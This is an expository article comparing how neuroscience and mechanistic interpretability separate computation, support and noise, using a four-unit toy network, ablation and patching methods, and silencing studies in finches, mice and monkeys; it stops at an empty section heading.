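# Telling computation from support and noise in brains and neural networks

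## What it means for activity to compute, to support or to be noise

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple units whose activity changes. Some of that activity carries the information a task needs, some keeps the system working, and some does neither. Neuroscientists have long tried to tell these apart by recording from nerve cells and by damaging or silencing them. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies how artificial networks arrive at their outputs. Its researchers use similar methods, but they can record every unit in a network and overwrite the activity of any of them. Both groups have sometimes mistaken one kind of activity for another.

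When a desktop computer adds 19 and 23, its processor uses a circuit called an adder, whose output voltages depend on the two numbers. If the 23 is changed to 24, some of those voltages change, later circuits respond to the difference, and the screen shows 43 instead of 42. The power supply is just as necessary, because no sum appears without it, but it delivers the same voltage whichever numbers are being added. Heat and stray interference make that voltage fluctuate slightly, but the fluctuations don't make the machine work any better or worse.

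The adder computes, the power supply supports, and the flicker is noise. *Computation* is activity whose particular values carry task information that later parts use to produce the output. *Support*, or housekeeping, is activity the system needs to work but whose values do not carry task information. *Noise* is variation that neither carries task information nor keeps the system working. Some philosophers reject this division, and even those who accept it must name a task before applying it. If the machine's job is to warn its owner of a power cut, the supply voltage carries the task information, and the adder may play no part.

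The three labels also don't cover activity that carries information about what a system is doing but that the system doesn't use. For example, part of the flicker comes from the processor, which draws slightly more current for some operations than for others. An eavesdropper with a sensitive meter can sometimes work out a secret key from this flicker, though no part of the machine uses it. Activity of this kind has caused a good deal of trouble in both fields.

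### Two senses of "function"

Calling activity "support" attributes a function to it, and philosophers of biology use "function" in two senses. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, ties function to a capacity that somebody wants to explain. A part has the function of doing F in a system if it can do F there and a good account of how the system does some larger thing G relies on that ability. For example, pumping is the heart's function relative to an account of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes. In the other sense, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in an organism's ancestors. Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, call this second sense "selected effect" function and Cummins's sense "causal role" function.

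What an object does now can differ from what it was made or selected to do. Cummins imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people have used it as a sundial for centuries, though nobody put it there for that purpose. Similarly, a trait may bring a benefit that played no part in its evolution, and an organ may lose the use it evolved for. Current and past functions also require different evidence. Anatomists can measure what a muscle does in the laboratory, even at lengths it never reaches in the living animal, whereas Amundson and Lauder think it virtually impossible to establish how selection acted on a particular structure in the past. In an artificial network, training plays roughly the role that selection plays in evolution, and a unit that training shaped for one kind of input may do something else, or nothing, on the task under study.

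Computation and support are causal-role notions, since they concern what activity does now. They therefore share a weakness of Cummins's account, which allows a great many effects to count as functions. If someone set out to explain the throbbing noise of the circulatory system, the heart would have the function of throbbing. Cummins replies that such an analysis explains very little, because the parts' abilities are hardly simpler than the whole's, but he admits that this is a matter of degree. For this reason, computation and support need to be defined relative to a stated task.

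Cummins also separates function from necessity, since a part can have a function even if the system can do without it. A person's left kidney clears waste from the blood, yet someone with a healthy right kidney can live without it. He gives the redundancy between the brain's two hemispheres as a less obvious case. An experimenter who removes a part and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the part was doing nothing.

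Experimenters also often don't look for support. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, accepts that many parts of brain circuits have noncognitive functions, such as maintenance or repair, but sets these aside because they tend to explain the part itself rather than the animal's behaviour in the experiment. That is a reasonable choice for a paper about behaviour, but it excludes support from the possible answers before the experiment begins.

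### Neurons and transformers

A neuron sends out spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Each spike releases chemicals at the neuron's contacts with other neurons, making those neurons more or less likely to spike. Experimenters often count spikes per second, and the count varies between showings of the same picture. Brains also contain glia, cells that do not normally fire such spikes. Cummins remarked in a footnote that there was some question whether glia belong to the nervous system or are "merely auxiliary to it". A lesion destroys a piece of tissue. Silencing stops the tissue's activity for a while, for instance with a drug or with optogenetics, which uses light on cells that have been genetically changed to be sensitive to it.

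An artificial neuron is much simpler. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is a number called its activation.

Most of the artificial networks that matter here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, slightly simplified, each layer updates it by addition:

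z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here z(l) is the residual stream at one position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention, and m(l) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions through several attention heads, each of which copies information from the current and earlier tokens, weighted by attention scores that sum to one. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

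In the equation, each layer adds to the same running sum, so a component's contribution can reach the output both directly and through later layers that respond to it.

### A network of four units

The methods for sorting activity are easiest to compare on a network small enough to check by hand. The network's task is to report its input x, which is set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. Its output is y = A × B. Unit A copies x and unit B is always 1, so y always equals x. Unit C also copies x, and unit D is set by a separate coin toss, independent of x, but the network doesn't use the value of either. So A computes, B supports, D is noise, and C is an unused copy of x.

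An observer who could only watch the units would start with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the input X and a unit U it is

I(X; U) = Σ p(x, u) log₂ [ p(x, u) / ( p(x) p(u) ) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values that occur and the answer comes out in bits. Someone who knows nothing about a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. With unit A only two pairs occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), each half the time. Each contributes ½ × log₂ [ ½ / (½ × ½) ], which is ½, so A carries 1 bit about x. The sum for C is the same. With B the pairs are (0, 1) and (1, 1), and since p(u = 1) is 1, both logarithms are log₂ 1, or zero. With D all four pairs occur equally often, p(x, u) equals p(x) p(u) in each, and the total is again zero.

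Nobody has the full table of probabilities for a real brain or model, so researchers train a classifier to guess the variable from recorded activity. Neuroscientists call this classifier a decoder, and interpretability researchers call it a probe. If it beats chance on data it wasn't trained on, the activity carries some information about the variable, but the system may not use that information.

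### Ablation, and what to put in the gap

Ablation removes a part's contribution and observes the output. For a unit U and an output f(x), the effect is

f(x | do(U = ũ)) − f(x)

where "do(U = ũ)" means that the experimenter forces U to the value ũ, whatever its inputs would have made it. The formula leaves open what ũ should be. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the average of U over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the value that U takes on some other input, drawn at random.

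In the four-unit network, the result depends on which ablation is used. Setting either A or B to zero makes y 0 on every input. Mean ablation sets A to ½, which makes y ½ on every input, but it leaves B unchanged because B is always 1. Resampling gives A its value from another coin toss, so y no longer depends on x, and it also leaves B unchanged. Ablating C or D in any of these ways has no effect on y.

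*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across a set of inputs and preserve whatever is constant across it. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues for the mean because it is the most general estimate of a unit's value when a later part of the network does not receive that value. Zero can be a highly unusual value for a unit, in which case setting the unit to zero sends later parts a strong signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but repeats them with mean ablation, noting that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state.

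The difference is large in real models. A circuit is a set of connected model parts that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. A common test keeps the circuit and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's original prediction survived this test in 33 percent of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3 percent when it was a resampled value. The paper's explanation is that most of what a model writes at a position pushes away from the token it finally predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this opposing activity, and the predicted token's logit can even end up higher than in the intact model. So zeroing makes B look like A, and it can also make a poor circuit look fairly good.

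Replacing an activation with its mean also has problems. Unit A never takes the value ½, and a real network may respond oddly to an activation that never occurs in normal use. The mean can also leak information about the input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that if researchers average separately at each token position and only one prompt in the dataset reaches the last position, the "average" there is that prompt's own value. The paper proposes optimal ablation instead, which replaces a part with the constant that hurts the model's performance least.

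Neuroscientists mostly lack this choice of ablations. A silenced neuron fires no spikes, so silencing is closest to zero ablation, and experimenters can seldom set a brain area to its average activity instead. If a behaviour fails when they silence an area, they therefore can't tell from that result alone whether the area resembles A or B.

### Patching and mediation

Patching replaces a part's activation with the value it has on another input, chosen by the experimenter. Here the obvious choice is the opposite input. Patching A then flips y every time. B has the same value on both inputs, so patching it changes nothing. Patching C flips C's value, but no unit receives the change, so y stays the same. Patching D doesn't affect y either, because D is a coin toss whose result no unit receives.

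The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate part, the mediator. The standard example, from Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, is a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Write x₀ for no drug and x₁ for the drug, M(x) for the amount of aspirin a patient takes under x, and Y(x, m) for the patient's outcome under x with aspirin intake m. Then

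Total effect = Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

Direct effect = Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

Indirect effect = Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

The indirect effect is the effect of a patch, in which researchers withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin he or she would have taken under treatment. Clinical trials can hardly ever do this, because researchers would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is possible in a neural network, because researchers can run the same sentence as often as they like under any intervention.

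Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find how much of this effect passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it has under "man". They did the same for attention heads, using sentences that test pronoun reference. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them at once.

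Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but need not in others, such as a network that multiplies. Suppose B copied x too, instead of staying at 1. The network would still be correct, since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, and the total effect of going from x = 0 to x = 1 would be 1. But patching A to 1 while x is 0 leaves the product at 0, because B is still 0, so the indirect effect through A is zero. The direct effect is also zero, because the product stays at 0 if A is held at 0 while x goes to 1. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. When x goes from 1 back to 0 with A held at 1, the output falls from 1 to 0. That direct effect is −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. Setting A to 0 while x is 1 also reduces the output to 0, so a patch in one direction can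 miss a part that a patch in the other direction would catch.

Vig and colleagues treat a change of input as the cause and a model component as the mediator, whereas McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause. They define the total effect of an attention layer as the change in the output when they replace its activation and let every later layer respond, which is what ablation measures. The direct effect is the change that travels straight along the residual stream to the logits, and the indirect effect is the change that goes through the later layers.

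### What each method can separate

| Unit | What it does | Information about x | Set to zero | Set to its average | Patched from the opposite input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | copies x (computation) | 1 bit | y is always 0 | y is always ½ | y flips |
| B | always 1 (support) | 0 bits | y is always 0 | no change | no change |
| C | copies x, unread | 1 bit | no change | no change | no change |
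| D | separate coin toss (noise) | 0 bits | no change | no change | no change |

Measuring information cannot distinguish A from C, because both carry the full bit and a perfect probe would decode x from either. Zero ablation rules out C but cannot distinguish A from B, even with more data, because the two ablated networks give the same output on every input.

Averaging and patching single out A, as most researchers want them to. But used alone, they don't distinguish B from D, although the network needs B to work. Activity counts as support when setting it to zero does damage but replacing it with its average does not. That classification depends on which inputs are tested. If B turned out to be 0 on some untested inputs, it would be a gate that carries information and would have to be relabeled.

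Combining mutual information with intervention does better than using mutual information alone. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) computes the mutual information between a cause and its effect when the experimenter sets the cause instead of just watching it. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) develops a closely related quantity that, unlike ordinary mutual information, is not symmetric between cause and effect. When the experimenter sets A to 0 or 1 at random, its setting carries 1 bit about y. For C and D the figure is zero. For B it depends on how often the experimenter switches B off. If B is never off, the figure is zero. If B is off half the time, y is 1 on only a quarter of runs, and B's setting carries about 0.31 bits about y. In general, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, this kind of control has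 no definite value until somebody specifies how often the cause takes each of its states.

A and B also resemble the tuning dial and the on-off switch of a radio, an example from the philosopher James Woodward. Neuroscientists would call A instructive, because it supplies information to the behaviour, and B permissive, because it only has to be active for the behaviour to occur. Biologists use the same two words about embryos. In that field, Calcott argues in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, "permissive" means more than weak control. A simple chemical signal can set off the formation of nearly a whole organised embryo. Biologists had expected the signal to contain the instructions, and when it proved to be only a switch, they had to look elsewhere for the source of the complexity. Finding that a brain area is permissive likewise raises the question of where the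 information comes from.

### The same gaps in both fields

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers keep meeting problems that neuroscientists met before them. One is the problem of A and C, the gap between information that a system represents and information that it uses. They note that researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise what they see. Similarly, language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. To test whether a system uses the information, Hu and colleagues recommend changing or removing it and checking whether later activity or behaviour changes as expected.

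Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention that alters behaviour shows that a part is relevant, but several accounts of what the part does may fit the same result, as with A and B under zero ablation. The rest of a brain or language model also reacts to damage, so a measured effect reflects that reaction as well as the missing part. Hu and colleagues ask for a stated hypothesis about the operation a part performs, with predictions about what should change and what should stay the same. For B, the hypothesis might be that it supplies a constant multiplier of 1. Replacing B with its average should then change nothing. Setting it to 2, a test the zero ablation result would not have suggested, should double the output when x is 1 and leave it at 0 when x is 0.

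Such tests are harder to run in an animal. Mace describes experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, in which researchers marked the cells that were active while a mouse explored one place, then reactivated them while it learned to fear another. The mouse froze when it was returned to the first place, even though nothing bad had happened to it there. The researchers concluded that the cells store the memory of the place. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. Two of them, storing the memory and only indexing a memory stored in the cortex, cannot both be right. An experimenter trying to choose between them would want to change one part of the circuit while holding the rest fixed, which no current technique allows in a living brain. Researchers do this routinely in transformers, where they more often disagree about which value to write in and which inputs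 to compare.

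## Silencing visual cortex and a songbird nucleus: instructing a behaviour or only permitting it

An adult zebra finch sings a courtship song that it learned when young, and sings it nearly the same way every time. The song's timing appears to come from HVC, a cluster of neurons in the forebrain. A smaller cluster, the nucleus interface (Nif), sends excitatory signals to HVC. The obvious way to find out what Nif adds to the song is to silence Nif and check how the song changes.

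Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced the songbird nucleus Nif with muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts neurons off. The five birds usually sang within 20 minutes of the injection, but their song had lost its structure and resembled the babbling of young birds just starting to learn. The syllables varied in length much as they do in birds that have lost HVC. In another five birds, the researchers destroyed Nif completely on both sides of the brain. Those birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before the operation.

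HVC lies close to Nif, so the drug might have leaked into HVC. To check, Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, nearer to HVC, and the song did not change. In two birds, they injected a third of the dose into Nif itself, and this still severely disrupted the song.

Rats showed the same conflict. Otchy and colleagues trained them to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Muscimol in the part of motor cortex that controls the paw badly disrupted the sequence in five rats. Yet in an earlier study from the same laboratory, rats that had lost a much larger volume of motor cortex could still do the task 5 to 10 days later. One rat went through both procedures. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky,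 who led the work, had accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that part of it. Ten days later, with no practice, the rat pressed the lever as well as before.

Neuroscientists usually attribute such conflicts to the brain learning to manage without the missing area. If so, temporary silencing gives the more accurate answer, because the animal has no time to adapt. Otchy and colleagues chose their two skills to test this explanation. An injured animal practises walking and reaching in its cage, but it cannot practise a timed lever sequence without the lever. The birds did not sing on the first day after surgery, so they had no practice that day either. Both skills still returned in each animal's own earlier form, so relearning could not explain the recovery.

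### How losing Nif disturbs HVC

To find out what happened during the silent days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on the same side of the brain with an electric current. They tried this in 11 birds, and the main results come from the four in which they destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif. These birds started singing again after little more than an hour.

HVC's background firing dropped as soon as the input from Nif stopped, then recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded. Even when a song was recognisable, HVC's activity followed a different pattern from before, though the new pattern was similar from one song to the next. By the second day the song was reliably back to normal. By the third, HVC's pattern differed from the original by no more than the usual drift in such recordings. The pattern's timing recovered mostly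 overnight and its strength mostly during the day. HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif, which suggests that the cause was the lost input rather than a direct effect of the current on HVC.

Otchy and colleagues built a computer model to see how this could work. It represents HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons, in which each group excites the next and every neuron also receives input from Nif. That input keeps the neurons close enough to their firing threshold for a volley of spikes from one group to set off the next. Without it, many neurons don't reach threshold, so the volley travels more slowly and often dies out partway along the chain. Each neuron then adjusts, for instance by lowering its threshold, until it fires at its usual rate again. This process, called homeostatic regulation, allows the volley to reach the end of the chain again.

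If the model is right, birds that have just lost Nif should sing more slowly and break off early, and real birds did both. The model recovered equally well if the neurons strengthened their connections or changed their electrical resistance instead. So we can't tell from the match with real birds which of these adjustments HVC makes, and Otchy and colleagues don't exclude other mechanisms.

In the model, the chain stores the order of the song. Nif keeps the chain excitable, much as unit B in the four-unit network supplied a constant 1, and silencing Nif resembles setting B to zero. But in the days after a lesion, HVC's neurons compensate for the missing drive, which is nearly equivalent to setting Nif to its average, so the lesion, though crude, was more informative here than the drug.

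These results fit a permissive role for Nif in song. Otchy and colleagues call a circuit "instructive" only if it contributes essential information or computation "not otherwise available to the system implementing ...". A circuit's role can differ from one behaviour to another. Nif, for example, probably has an instructive role when a young bird learns to imitate its tutor, and rats need motor cortex to learn the lever sequence in the first place.

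It is less certain how easily the song breaks down when Nif is disturbed. An earlier attempt to inactivate Nif reversibly in adult birds found no obvious effect, though Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative, partly because it is unclear how much drug the birds received. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), researchers gave Nif neurons a light-sensitive channel and shone light on their endings in HVC. The light changed HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds, but 200-millisecond pulses had no measurable effect on the songs of four birds. Such pulses are a far milder disturbance than a dose of muscimol, so the light and muscimol findings may well be compatible.

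### Why recovery does not prove a permissive role

Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies*, doubt that every area whose loss an animal can overcome is permissive, because another circuit may take over the work of an instructive one. They report that some researchers have argued for roughly that rule.

For example, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, animals that permanently lose one of the two have only temporary trouble making quick eye movements, but losing both causes a lasting deficit. An animal that recovers from losing its frontal eye field evidently has a second route, so its recovery doesn't show that the frontal eye field supplied no information.

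*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* (Quintana, Bounds et al., 2025) describes two more conflicts. The first involves barrel cortex, which receives signals from a rodent's whiskers. Silencing it briefly with light impairs performance on a whisker task, but animals that lose it permanently recover within about two days. Unlike the recovery of the finches and rats, theirs depends on experience. Either they learn to use another area, or barrel cortex was only permissive and activity downstream needed time to stabilise. In the second, mice that had lost auditory cortex could tell pure tones apart again within hours, but mice whose auditory cortex was kept silent for just as long did not recover.

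Time alone can't explain that last difference. Slonina and colleagues suggest that it may arise because silencing usually leaves some activity behind, which downstream areas may keep treating as valid input even though it no longer carries information about the sound. A lesion leaves no such misleading signal. In their survey of auditory cortex, permanent lesions in rodents cause little or no trouble in telling frequencies apart, while the effects of temporary inactivation range from mild to severe.

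Language models also appear to compensate when researchers remove parts of them, even without any further training to adjust their weights.

### Three stages of silencing in mouse visual cortex

Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations and tried it on primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex. Their mice learned to lick a spout when a striped patch appeared on a screen. The patches came in six contrasts, and a quarter of trials had no patch, to measure how often the mice licked anyway (the false alarm rate). The researchers then measured each mouse's detection threshold, which is higher when vision is poorer. They defined it as the contrast at which the mouse's hit rate was halfway between its false alarm rate and its best hit rate.

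Silencing V1 and removing it again gave conflicting results. Silencing it on some trials sharply raised the threshold in ten mice. In seven mice that had V1 cut out on one side, the threshold rose, then recovered substantially but not completely over the next week or so. The surgery also caused the loss of many neurons on the same side of the brain in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1. The lasting part of the deficit might have come from this loss.

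For the main experiment, the team gave excitatory neurons in the V1 of 13 mice a protein that shuts them down under blue light. This silencing could last a whole session and still be reversible. In the first stage, the light came on in a third of trials, for about two seconds at a time, over six daily sessions. In the second, it stayed on from before each session began until the end, 57 minutes on average, again for six sessions. V1 worked normally for the rest of the day. In the third stage, the light again came on in only a third of trials. A transition day separated each stage from the next, with half a session of each kind. The analysis covers only the first four sessions of the third stage, because some mice saw the wrong contrasts in the last two.

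Quintana and colleagues compare three explanations, which make the same predictions for the first two stages and differ in the third:

| Explanation | Light on a third of trials | Light on all session | Light on a third of trials again |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and an area downstream readjusts to its loss | impaired | recovers | no effect |
| V1 is instructive, and mice permanently relearn the task by another route | impaired | recovers | no effect |
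| V1 is the default source of information, and another route serves only while V1 stays silent | impaired | recovers | impaired again |

Only an effect in the third stage could have settled whether V1 is instructive or permissive. Quintana and colleagues write that if there had been no effect, V1 would probably be permissive. But by their own account, permanent relearning would also produce no effect.

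The mice became impaired again when brief silencing returned. During the first stage, the light had raised their thresholds severely. On the first transition day, when it stayed on for half a session, they did no better than on ordinary silenced trials. By the next day they had largely recovered, and their thresholds were statistically indistinguishable from those on unlit trials at the end of the first stage. (A figure legend implies that they had not yet recovered that day, but its three p-values are the ones the main text gives for the transition day, so this looks like a copying error.) After the return to brief silencing, lit and unlit trials already differed within the second transition day, and by the fourth full session the mice did as badly under the light as they had at the end of the first stage.

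Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive. Mice normally use V1 to detect the patches, switch to another source when V1 stays silent for long enough, and rely on V1 again once it is available.

### Does V1 really instruct?

The light didn't silence V1 completely. In recordings from three mice, brief light reduced the response to a full-contrast patch by about 83 percent. Continuous light reduced it by about 76 percent after 40 minutes, which is shorter than an average session. Perhaps the mice learned to use the weak signal that remained instead of switching to another area. V1 would then still be a source of information, so this possibility does little to weaken the claim that V1 is instructive, but it does more to weaken the claim that other regions compensate. The lesions are better evidence for compensation, because those mice improved with the tissue gone. They also recovered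 more slowly and less fully than the mice under the light. Leftover V1 activity under the light could explain the difference, but so could the surgery and the damage to the thalamus.

A slow readjustment downstream, like the one in HVC, doesn't fit the schedule of V1 silencing. HVC needed hours to days to recover from the permanent loss of Nif. V1 was silent for only about an hour a day, so any downstream adjustment during a session had some 23 hours of normal input in which to fade. The mice should then have begun each session badly and improved as it went on. Quintana and colleagues looked for this pattern, but found that hit rates in the first fifth of a session were similar to those at the end of the session before.

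That check could miss a fast adjustment. The first fifth of an average session lasts about 11 minutes, and the light was already on when the session began. Suppose V1 only keeps some downstream area excitable, and that this area can compensate for V1's silence within a few minutes and reverse the change just as quickly. Two seconds of light would be too short for the area to adjust, so the mice would fail in the first and third stages. It would have time to adjust during a whole session, and any early dip in performance would be too brief to show in the average. The results would then match the bottom row of the table, with V1 permissive throughout.

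The first transition day counts against this explanation. The mice spent half a session under continuous light that day and, on average, did not recover. The downstream area would have to adjust slowly the first time and quickly from then on, as if it had learned when to adjust. That is possible, but it is more contrived than supposing the mice learned to use another source of information. It would help to look more closely at the first minutes after the light comes on, and to record from the superior colliculus, which Quintana and colleagues mention as an area that might readjust. Otchy and colleagues had the advantage of recording from the area they suspected.

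Even with better timing, the experiment would be limited because all three stages change whether V1 is active, not what it signals. V1's firing varies with contrast, so it carries the relevant information, but so would a copy of the stimulus that the rest of the brain never used. Silencing V1 would also impair the mice if it only kept other regions working. The return of the deficit makes the firing and the impairment more persuasive together, but doesn't quite show that the mice use V1's signal to detect the patch. Writing a false signal into V1, and finding that mice report a patch that isn't there, would be closer to the patching that researchers do in artificial networks.

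Some of the difficulty is in how "instructive" is defined. Under Otchy and colleagues' definition, an instructive area supplies something the system can't get elsewhere, and mice that recover without V1 evidently can get it elsewhere. Quintana and colleagues leave out that condition and ask which source the animal uses by default. Their definition is more useful for deciding what computes, because V1 may be doing the job in a mouse that could learn to manage without it, just as the left kidney does in someone with two healthy ones.

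### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Papers on silencing experiments often call an area "necessary" for a behaviour, and papers on stimulation often call one "sufficient". Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, compares this usage with the words' meanings in logic, where an area is necessary for a behaviour only if the behaviour never occurs without it. Nif is not necessary for song in that sense, nor is motor cortex for the lever presses. Silencing Nif with muscimol showed only that song fails in the first hours afterwards.

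Calling an area "sufficient" for a behaviour is an even stronger claim. Taken logically, it means that activating the area is all the behaviour requires, but a mouse can't cry out without lungs, however strongly an experimenter stimulates its brainstem. Lindsay thinks that objection may be trivial, but a similar one applies inside the brain. Whether stimulating one area produces a behaviour depends on the state of the circuits in between, which neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) can change drastically. Experimenters seldom measure that state, so a slightly different set-up may give a different result. Lindsay concludes that sufficiency is always conditional and that researchers should study the conditions.

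Another weakness of stimulation is that it doesn't reveal which circuit an animal normally relies on. A pulse of current in either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes the eyes jump, but this doesn't show which of them the animal relies on when it looks at something of its own accord. Ölveczky, who wrote the 2015 paper with Otchy and Wolff, told Scientific American that optogenetics may likewise show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. In the paper, he and his colleagues conclude that Nif and motor cortex can influence the two skills but normally do not.

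Lindsay mentions a proposal by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara to replace the two words with "indispensable" and "inducing". "Inducing" is an improvement because it means only that the stimulation set something off. "Indispensable" sounds too strong for V1, which mice need when it is silenced for two seconds during a trial but can largely do without when it is silenced for an hour a day. A claim about silencing has to include how long the silencing lasted and what the animal had a chance to learn in that time. This also applies to negative results, such as those from parietal cortex, where activity closely tracks an animal's choices but silencing has sometimes hardly changed them.

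## Choice signals in the cortex: used, unread or caused by movement

Much of the argument about parietal cortex in macaque monkeys concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). In a typical experiment, a monkey watches a moving pattern, judges which way it is moving overall, and reports its decision by looking at one of two targets. While the monkey watches, many LIP neurons fire at a steadily increasing rate if it is about to choose the target they respond to, and the rate rises faster when the motion is stronger. Neurons would behave this way if they added up evidence until there was enough for a decision. The evidence seems to come from the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons each respond best to one direction of motion.

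### Choice probability

A neuron's firing varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus is exactly the same. If the motion is weak, the monkey's choices vary too. Choice probability measures whether the two vary together. It compares two trials with the same stimulus, one on which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction and one on which it chose the opposite direction, and gives the chance that the neuron fired more on the first. A value of 0.5 means firing and choice are unrelated, and a value of 1 means firing predicts the choice perfectly.

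Neuroscientists originally took a value above 0.5 as a sign that the neuron influences the decision. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) says that later work favoured the view that the decision feeds back to the neuron. Other factors, such as reward or movement planning, could also affect both the neuron and the decision.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, found that silencing MT impaired monkeys' motion judgements far more than silencing LIP, the opposite of what we would expect if choice probability measured influence. In their two monkeys, choice probability averaged 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. The researchers injected muscimol where they had found the most neurons typical of each area, and used electrodes to confirm that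 the neurons had gone quiet. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5 percent. It recovered when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, so drowsiness did not cause the drop. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance, and the monkeys did not start to favour either target.

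The drug in LIP did affect the monkeys' choices when they were free to look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9 percent less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether other areas were compensating. Performance did not change within a session or across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, so that the other hemisphere could help less, and silencing again had no clear effect. They accept that other areas might still have compensated immediately.

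### LIP deficits that fade

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find a deficit. They silenced LIP on one side in four monkeys, three with muscimol and one with a drug that acts on a genetically introduced receptor. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. This bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by the five hundredth. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys given muscimol.

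Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout each session, so some other tissue must have compensated. The compensation was specific to the task, and at the end of the experiment two of the monkeys still tended to ignore a treat on the affected side.

Katz and colleagues had looked for this kind of fading and not found it. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, and they suspect that the smaller injections spared enough of LIP for the remaining neurons to compensate almost immediately. In their fourth monkey, the size of the bias depended strongly on the dose, which fits this explanation. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. They did not test that idea, and Katz and colleagues had also found no impairment with the moving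 dots used in earlier studies.

The new results show that LIP can influence these decisions, but what it contributes is less clear. Silencing it biased the monkeys against one side, but its effect on their sensitivity was inconsistent. If LIP constantly biased choices towards targets on one side, whatever the motion, silencing it would cause a bias against that side. Its activity would then resemble that of unit B in the four-unit network. Jeurissen and colleagues think silencing would also cause a bias if LIP represents the evidence, because the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both choices. As with mouse visual cortex, silencing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

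### How an unread neuron can predict a choice

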